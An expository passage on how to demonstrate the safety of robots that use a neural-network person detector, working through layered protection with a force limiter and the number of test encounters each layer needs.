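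The methods of proof also differ. Engineers can calculate the hardware failure rate because they know from long experience how switches and relays wear out. A neural network does not wear out, but it makes the same mistake whenever the same input recurs, so its error rate depends on where the robot works and who is there. Moving the robot from a warehouse to a nursery could greatly change that rate, even if the robot itself stayed the same.

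Manufacturers can make safety easier to prove by testing each protective layer separately. Suppose a robot meets ten people an hour and must cause less than one serious injury per million hours. If its person detector were the only protection, it could miss at most one person in 10 million, and the manufacturer would need about 30 million staged encounters without a miss to show this with 95% confidence.

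If a force limiter prevents serious injury in all but one of 1,000 cases where the detector misses someone, the detector may miss one person in 10,000. About 30,000 encounters without a miss would support the figure for the detector, and 3,000 contacts without a serious injury would support the figure for the limiter. Together, that is roughly a thousandth of the original number of tests. The confidence that both limits hold is somewhat lower, but still at least 90%.

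This saving depends on testing the force limiter in the situations where the detector fails. If the detector mainly misses people who crouch, the arm is likely to hit them in the face, where the contact limits allow no impact. Tests with a standing dummy would then give accurate results for a different kind of collision from the one likely to happen.
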